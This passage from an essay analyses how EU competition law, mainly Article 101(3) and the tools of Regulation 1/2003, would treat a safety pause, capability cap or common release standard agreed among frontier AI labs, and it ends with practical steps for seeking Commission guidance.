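The table assumes that the labs have 90% of the market, remain free to set their own prices, and face some outside competition.

| Design | What happens to the contest for better models | Likely result under the fourth condition |
|---|---|---|
| Short triggered pause | It stops for the failed model and similar ones, then resumes | Probably passes if pauses are rare and each lab can resume separately |
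| Open-ended pause | It stops until the labs agree to restart | Probably fails |
| Uniform cap | Labs below the cap can catch up, but nobody can go beyond it | Doubtful at first, and probably fails once several labs reach the cap |
| Cap that freezes the ranking | Each lab keeps its place | Almost certainly fails |

An open-ended pause cannot qualify under the rule on temporary elimination of competition, because nobody knows when competition will return. It also gives the labs joint control over when to restart, and a lab that is behind has a strong incentive to vote to extend the pause.

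A uniform cap still leaves labs room to compete. Suppose three labs have capability scores of 150, 140 and 130, and the cap is 160. The weaker labs can still overtake the leader before it reaches the cap, and a newcomer has a fixed target. Once they all reach 160, prices may fall sharply because the models are so alike. But buyers would never get a model that scores 170 from these labs. Since the leading labs are only a few months apart, they might all reach the cap soon.

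Suppose the labs instead agree to improve by no more than five points a year. After two years the scores are 160, 150 and 140, and the gaps have not changed. A start-up with a score of 100 that accepted the same rule would need twelve years to reach 160. The limit protects the leader from everyone else in the agreement, even though it may look gentler than a cap because progress never stops. The limit resembles the detergent makers' promise to leave their market positions unchanged.

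Labs could freeze their competitive ranking without meaning to. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into pieces, so thezvi thinks it is fine to start by following each lab's models over time. That works well for measuring progress, but a rule that each lab may improve only so much on its own last model would keep the labs in their current order. Critics already suspect the leaders of wanting this. According to AIAIAI.FYI, White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, although that plan relies on government rules instead of a private pact.

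OpenAI's second principle could preserve some competition under a cap. If each lab may exceed a limit as soon as an independent body finds its safeguards sufficient, each has a reason to improve its safeguards faster than its rivals, because the first to qualify can sell a better model before the others. The labs would lose this incentive if they all had to wait for the slowest or approve one another's safeguards.

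## How could labs find out in advance whether their agreement is lawful?

Labs could design a pause or a release standard to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3) and still not know whether a judge would agree that it does. Until 2004, they could have asked the European Commission for an exemption.

### The change of 2004

Under Regulation 17 of 1962, companies notified their agreements to the Commission, which alone could grant an exemption. Notification also protected them from fines for what they did while they waited for a decision. The washing-machine makers signed their agreement in September 1997 but did not get their exemption until January 2000, two years after they had dropped the first models.

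The notification system gave companies some certainty but overloaded the Commission. By the late 1960s the Commission had a backlog of tens of thousands of notifications, most of them for harmless agreements, and over the years it closed most files with an informal letter instead of a decision. Secret cartels did not notify their agreements. Regulation 1/2003 ended notification on 1 May 2004 so that the Commission could concentrate on serious infringements, and it gave national courts and competition authorities the power to apply Article 101(3).

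According to the *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), companies are generally well placed to judge their own agreements, because they know the facts and can consult block exemptions, guidelines and earlier decisions. This is true for a routine distribution agreement, but labs have no earlier decision on AI safety to consult.

### Why a good legal opinion is not enough

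In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on rates for years. An Austrian court had accepted their arrangement as a minor cartel under national law, and a specialist law firm had advised them that it was lawful. The Court of Justice held that a company can still be fined if a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision led it to misjudge the law. Only precise assurances from the competent authority can create a legally protected expectation.

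A national competition authority cannot assure labs that their agreement complies with Article 101. In *Tele2 Polska* (2011), the Court held that only the Commission may formally find that EU competition law has not been breached. A national authority may decide only that it has no grounds to act. A law firm's opinion, however thorough, does not give a lab a defence either, though it is evidence that the lab took care, which might reduce a fine.

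Labs could also face claims for damages if their agreement proves unlawful. Under a 2014 directive, companies that break competition law together are jointly and severally liable, so a customer can usually claim the whole loss from one lab, which must then recover the others' shares. A Dutch judge might also accept evidence about catastrophic risk that a German judge finds speculative. Either judge could refer a question to the Court of Justice, but an answer takes about a year and a half, and the Court leaves the facts to the national judge. Labs cannot put a question to the Court themselves. They also cannot get a ruling by staging a lawsuit against each other, because the Court has refused since *Foglia v Novello* (1980) to answer questions from such disputes.

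### Guidance letters

The labs' most realistic option is to ask the Commission for a guidance letter, which explains how it thinks Article 101 applies to a particular agreement. The legal basis for these letters is thin, as it comes from a recital of Regulation 1/2003 that leaves the Commission free to give informal guidance on new questions. Its 2022 notice sets out when it will do so.

Two conditions apply. First, the case law, the Commission's guidelines and earlier letters must leave the question without a clear enough answer. Second, a public answer must add to legal certainty, given at least one of four factors: the economic importance of the product, the Commission's own priorities, the size of the investments, and the likelihood that other companies will do the same. All four factors would support giving a public answer on a safety agreement between frontier labs.

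A request for a guidance letter might still fail for other reasons. The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, so planning must be well advanced. The executives' posts of September 2026 were far too vague. The Commission also normally refuses once the agreement is before a court or competition authority in the EU, or if the Court of Justice is considering a similar question. *Buist v. Anthropic* does not count because it is in California, but a single customer's lawsuit in Amsterdam would, as would a national investigation that began with a competitor's complaint.

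Companies that meet the strict criteria for informal guidance still have no right to an answer, because the Commission can always decline in favour of more urgent cases. *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2022) criticises the regime for giving these companies only the chance to apply.

#### The record so far

The Commission never issued any guidance under its previous notice, from 2004, according to Agence Europe's *Call for feedback on revised antitrust informal guidance notice*. The new notice also started slowly. The Dutch law firm De Brauw (2025) notes that companies seem to have submitted no sustainability plans for almost three years. Then, in July 2025, the Commission issued two guidance letters at once.

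The first concerned APM Terminals' plan to buy electric container carriers together with other port operators. CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions* (2025) lists the main safeguards. Each operator must remain free to buy on its own, the pooled demand must stay below a cap, and the operators may exchange only the sensitive information strictly necessary for the plan. The guidance applies for five years.

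The second letter went to carmakers that wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to standard essential patents, the patents needed to comply with technical standards, in this case for connected cars. One of the letter's conditions was that the group's share of demand not exceed 15%, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*. The German competition authority had already given guidance to the same group in 2024, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025).

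These letters are encouraging about the procedure but offer little evidence of how the Commission would treat a pause. Both groups were buying or negotiating together, and Freshfields describes both projects as open and voluntary. Given the safeguards, the Commission had no Article 101 concerns about the port operators' plan, so its letter is not a precedent for exempting a serious restriction because of its benefits. Five labs with 90% of EU revenue also hold a much larger share of their market than a group with 15% of demand.

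#### What a letter is worth

A company that relies on a letter in good faith will in principle not have to pay a European Commission fine. However, the Commission can revoke the letter in the public interest, and it can investigate the same agreement without revoking the letter first. The company loses this protection if it gave inaccurate information or if the facts have materially changed.

Changing facts are a particular problem for AI. If the letter covers a standard with six tests and the labs replace four of them when the next generation of models arrives, a challenger could argue that the letter no longer applies. The labs should therefore describe how they will choose and update tests, and ask the Commission to assess that procedure as well as the current tests.

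National courts and authorities may take a letter into account, but they don't have to. A letter therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a customer's claim for damages.

Asking for guidance also carries a risk. The Commission keeps whatever the labs send, even if they withdraw the request, and may use it to open an investigation. The risk is much smaller if the labs ask before they begin cooperating. They can discuss the request with Commission officials informally and in confidence before submitting it.

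#### Has any lab asked?

Constantin reported that nobody had asked the European Commission for clearance when Amodei requested a US waiver in September 2026. A lab could have asked since then without outsiders knowing, because the Commission publishes the letters it issues but not the requests it receives. *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025), by the law firm A&L Goodbody, names AI among the sectors in which companies might follow the port operators' example.

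### A formal finding under Article 10

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 offers much stronger protection. It allows the Commission to decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets all four conditions for exemption. Under Article 16, national courts may not contradict a Commission decision, so a judge who thought the decision was wrong would have to ask the Court of Justice whether it was valid.

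Labs cannot apply for such a finding, because the Commission makes one only on its own initiative and only where the EU's public interest requires it. The regulation reserves these findings for exceptional cases, particularly new types of agreement on which there is no settled law. By 2022 the Commission had apparently never made one, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). By contrast, it adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

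I can't easily think of a better candidate for a Commission finding than a safety agreement among frontier labs. It is new, it matters to the whole EU, and conflicting national judgments could make it unworkable. But the Commission would have to publish a summary, give outsiders at least a month to comment and consult the national authorities. Mistral or another competitor could then challenge the finding in court, as Matra did when the Commission exempted Ford and Volkswagen. The Commission has never made such a finding, even about port equipment or generic medicines, and may not want to start with a six-month halt in AI development.

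### Commitment decisions

If the Commission is already investigating, companies can offer to change their conduct, and under Article 9 the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. It uses this power regularly. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) describes two examples from that year: Microsoft agreed to sell its office software without Teams at a lower price, and the glass maker Corning agreed to give up exclusive supply deals. Both were suspected of abusing a dominant position, but Article 9 also covers agreements between competitors. For example, container shipping lines gave commitments on how they announce prices.

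Labs could offer commitments to save part of an agreement after the Commission has started investigating it. They might offer to let each lab resume as soon as its own model passed testing, or to send test results through an independent body. The Commission does not accept commitments where it intends to impose a fine, so labs could not count on this option for an open-ended pause or a cap.

A commitment decision does not declare the remaining agreement lawful. In *Gasorba* (2017), the tenants of a Spanish service station challenged their supply contract with Repsol, although the Commission had accepted commitments from Repsol about contracts of that type. The Court of Justice held that a national court could still examine the contract and declare it void, and that it should treat the Commission's preliminary concerns as an indication that the contract restricts competition. A customer suing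 the labs could therefore cite the Commission's preliminary concerns about their agreement.

If a company breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its turnover without proving that the original conduct was unlawful. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show millions of users the choice of web browsers it had promised.

### A block exemption or new guidelines

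A block exemption would protect labs best, because it binds national courts as well as the Commission. For agreements between competitors, the Commission's power to adopt one comes mainly from a Council regulation of 1971, which covers joint research, specialisation and "the application of standards". Agreement B, the common release standard, fits the last category. A pause or a cap does not obviously fit any of them, so the Commission would probably need the Council to extend its powers before it could exempt either.

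The procedure is slow. legalblog.ie's *EU rules on concerted practices and agreements between companies* explains that the Commission must consult a committee of national authorities, publish a draft for comment, and limit the exemption to a certain period. Even updating an old exemption can take years. The review of the 2014 exemption for technology licences began in late 2022, and the revised exemption took effect on 1 May 2026, a date The Brussels Times' *EU overhauls tech licensing rules, reshaping competition limits* reported when the Commission adopted the new rules. Frontier models changed greatly in that time. The Commission also usually exempts a category of agreements only once it knows such agreements well, and nobody has experience with safety agreements between rival AI labs.

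The Commission needs no special powers to issue new guidelines, which could appear much sooner. It could publish a short list of the kinds of safety cooperation that normally raise no concern. The sustainability chapter has such a list, including joint awareness campaigns and shared databases on suppliers (Morrison Foerster, *Sustainability and Antitrust*). For AI, the list might include common test methods, a shared record of incidents, and warnings about dangerous faults, as long as the warnings leave out release plans. Such a list would cover most of agreement A, on shared testing.

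Guidelines can leave the hardest questions open, though. Morrison Foerster criticises the Commission for not saying when a fall in quality is "significant" under the soft safe harbour for sustainability standards. The assessment of agreement B depends almost entirely on how that word is interpreted.

### Two faster models

#### Medicines in the pandemic

The Commission can act quickly when it chooses to. In spring 2020, hospitals were running short of intensive care medicines, and generic drug makers wanted to coordinate production. On 8 April, four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the Commission published its temporary framework and sent a comfort letter to the drug makers' trade association, Medicines for Europe.

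The manufacturers could share information about capacity and stocks and decide who would make which medicine. In return, they had to admit any manufacturer that wanted to take part, keep a record of what they exchanged and show it to the Commission. They could not discuss prices, and they had to stop cooperating once the risk of shortages ended. The Commission issued a second letter in March 2021, for an event at which vaccine developers could meet companies with spare factories. It withdrew the framework in October 2022, on the day it adopted the new notice (IEU Monitoring, 2022).

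A framework for agreement A could copy nearly all of these terms. A lab that discovered a dangerous fault would warn the others through an independent body and keep a record for the Commission. Agreement C, the triggered pause, fits these terms badly because it reduces output. Timing is also a problem, because the port operators waited about seven months for their letter, which is longer than the whole pause. Labs would have to ask the Commission about the scheme before any model failed a test, and then treat each pause as an application of the scheme it had already reviewed.

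#### Wine in Occitanie

Farming is the only industry whose members have a right to be told in advance whether their agreement is lawful. Article 210a of Regulation 1308/2013 exempts certain sustainability agreements from Article 101(1). At least one party must be a farmer or other agricultural producer. The agreement must aim for a higher standard than the law requires on the environment, pesticides and antibiotic resistance, or animal health and welfare, and its restrictions must be indispensable. The parties do not have to prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.

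Farmers can go ahead with an agreement without asking anyone first. If they do ask, the Commission must give its opinion within four months of receiving a complete request. If it later finds that the agreement no longer meets the conditions, it declares that Article 101(1) applies from then on, but not to what farmers did earlier in reliance on the opinion.

The first opinion, in July 2025, concerned wine growers in Occitanie, France, who wanted to set guide prices for six sustainably produced grape varieties. Competitors who agreed on guide prices in almost any other industry would expect a fine, but the European Commission explained that this kind of price coordination may be lawful if it is strictly necessary for specific sustainability goals.

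Labs cannot use the agricultural exclusion, but the deadline does not depend on the Treaty's special rules for agriculture. The EU could give companies in other sectors a right to an opinion within four months while keeping all four conditions of Article 101(3). I think that would help agreement B more than a vague promise of flexibility.

### Will the reform of Regulation 1/2003 help?

Such a right would most obviously be added through the reform of Regulation 1/2003. In its July 2025 call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) identified two main areas for change: parts of its own procedures, and the risk that national authorities and courts apply the rules differently. More consistent enforcement would help labs, since conflicting national decisions are one of their main risks.

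But the Commission's announced aims are mostly about enforcement, and they do not include a return to notification. It wants simpler procedures, quicker investigations and powers suited to fast-changing markets. Companies, law firms, associations and others sent 73 responses to the consultation, according to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), and the Commission discussed the options with them at a workshop in December 2025.

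The proposal planned for the third quarter of 2026 does not seem to have appeared by early December, so a lab deciding on an agreement this winter must use the existing tools.

### A file for agreement B

Suppose the five labs in the running example have drafted their release standard and want to know whether they can sign it. Each should keep a file that would serve for a guidance request now and for a lawsuit later. The Commission expects applicants to supply most of the first four items anyway:

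1. The full text of the standard, the names of the parties, the rules for updating the tests and the powers of the independent body that runs them.
2. The labs' own analysis under Article 101, including the arguments against them, and an explanation of what is new about the question.
3. A declaration that, as far as they know, no EU court or competition authority is dealing with the agreement.
4. A marked list of business secrets, because the Commission publishes its letters.
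5. Invitations to other developers, including Mistral and start-ups, with their comments and the labs' replies.
6. A comparison with Article 55 of the AI Act, showing which tests go further than the law requires.
7. Evidence that less restrictive methods, such as a voluntary label, worked less well.
8. Test results showing which faults the standard caught, and how much each release slipped.

The last item needs the most care. If the labs apply the standard to their past twenty releases, they might find that it would have delayed three by two weeks, one by ten weeks and the other sixteen not at all. The average delay would be 0.8 weeks, but the labs should report the ten-week case too, because an authority that found it later would distrust the rest of the file.

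They can also estimate the cost. In the running example, a six-month pause costs EU buyers €20 billion, or about €770 million a week. If the cost is proportional to the length of the delay, delaying every lab's next model by two weeks would cost about €1.5 billion, or €8.50 for each of 180 million buyers. If each buyer values the tested model's extra reliability at €20, that benefit alone would offset the cost of a delay of up to four and a half weeks.

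In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice confirmed that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not confidential in a Commission investigation. Confidentiality covers communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If a lab's legal department in San Francisco wrote a frank memo assessing the agreement, the memo could therefore be used as evidence.

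The labs should next ask the AI Office what the AI Act already requires. The Office does not decide competition cases, but its answer would show how much the agreement adds to those requirements. Then they should talk informally to the Commission's competition department and submit a few narrow questions, such as whether AI safety is a sustainability objective, whether a two-week delay counts as a significant fall in quality, and whether an independent body may hold results for unreleased models. The Commission can answer some questions and leave others, so narrow questions are more likely to get an answer than "Is our agreement lawful?"

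The possible answers protect the labs to very different degrees:

| Source of the answer | Against a Commission fine | Against action by a national authority | Against a customer's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's opinion | None, though it may reduce the fine | None, though it may reduce the fine | None |
| Informal view of a national authority | None | That authority is unlikely to act, but others may | None, though it may persuade the judge |
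| Guidance letter | Good, if the facts were accurate and have not changed | Persuasive only | Persuasive only |
| New Commission guidelines | Good, if the agreement follows them | Persuasive only | Persuasive only |
| Commitment decision | Good, if the labs keep their promises | None | None, and it may help the customer |
| Article 10 finding | Strong while the facts hold | Strong while the facts hold | Strong while the facts hold |
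| Block exemption | Strong until withdrawn | Strong until withdrawn | Strong until withdrawn |

The labs should not start applying the standard while they wait for the Commission's answer. In the meantime, they can run the tests separately, and each can decide alone to hold back a model that fails. If the answer is favourable, they should note when the letter expires and check the facts again before each major change to the tests. If they also want protection against claims by customers, they can suggest a finding under Article 10 in the same request, since the request already contains the facts and arguments the Commission would need.
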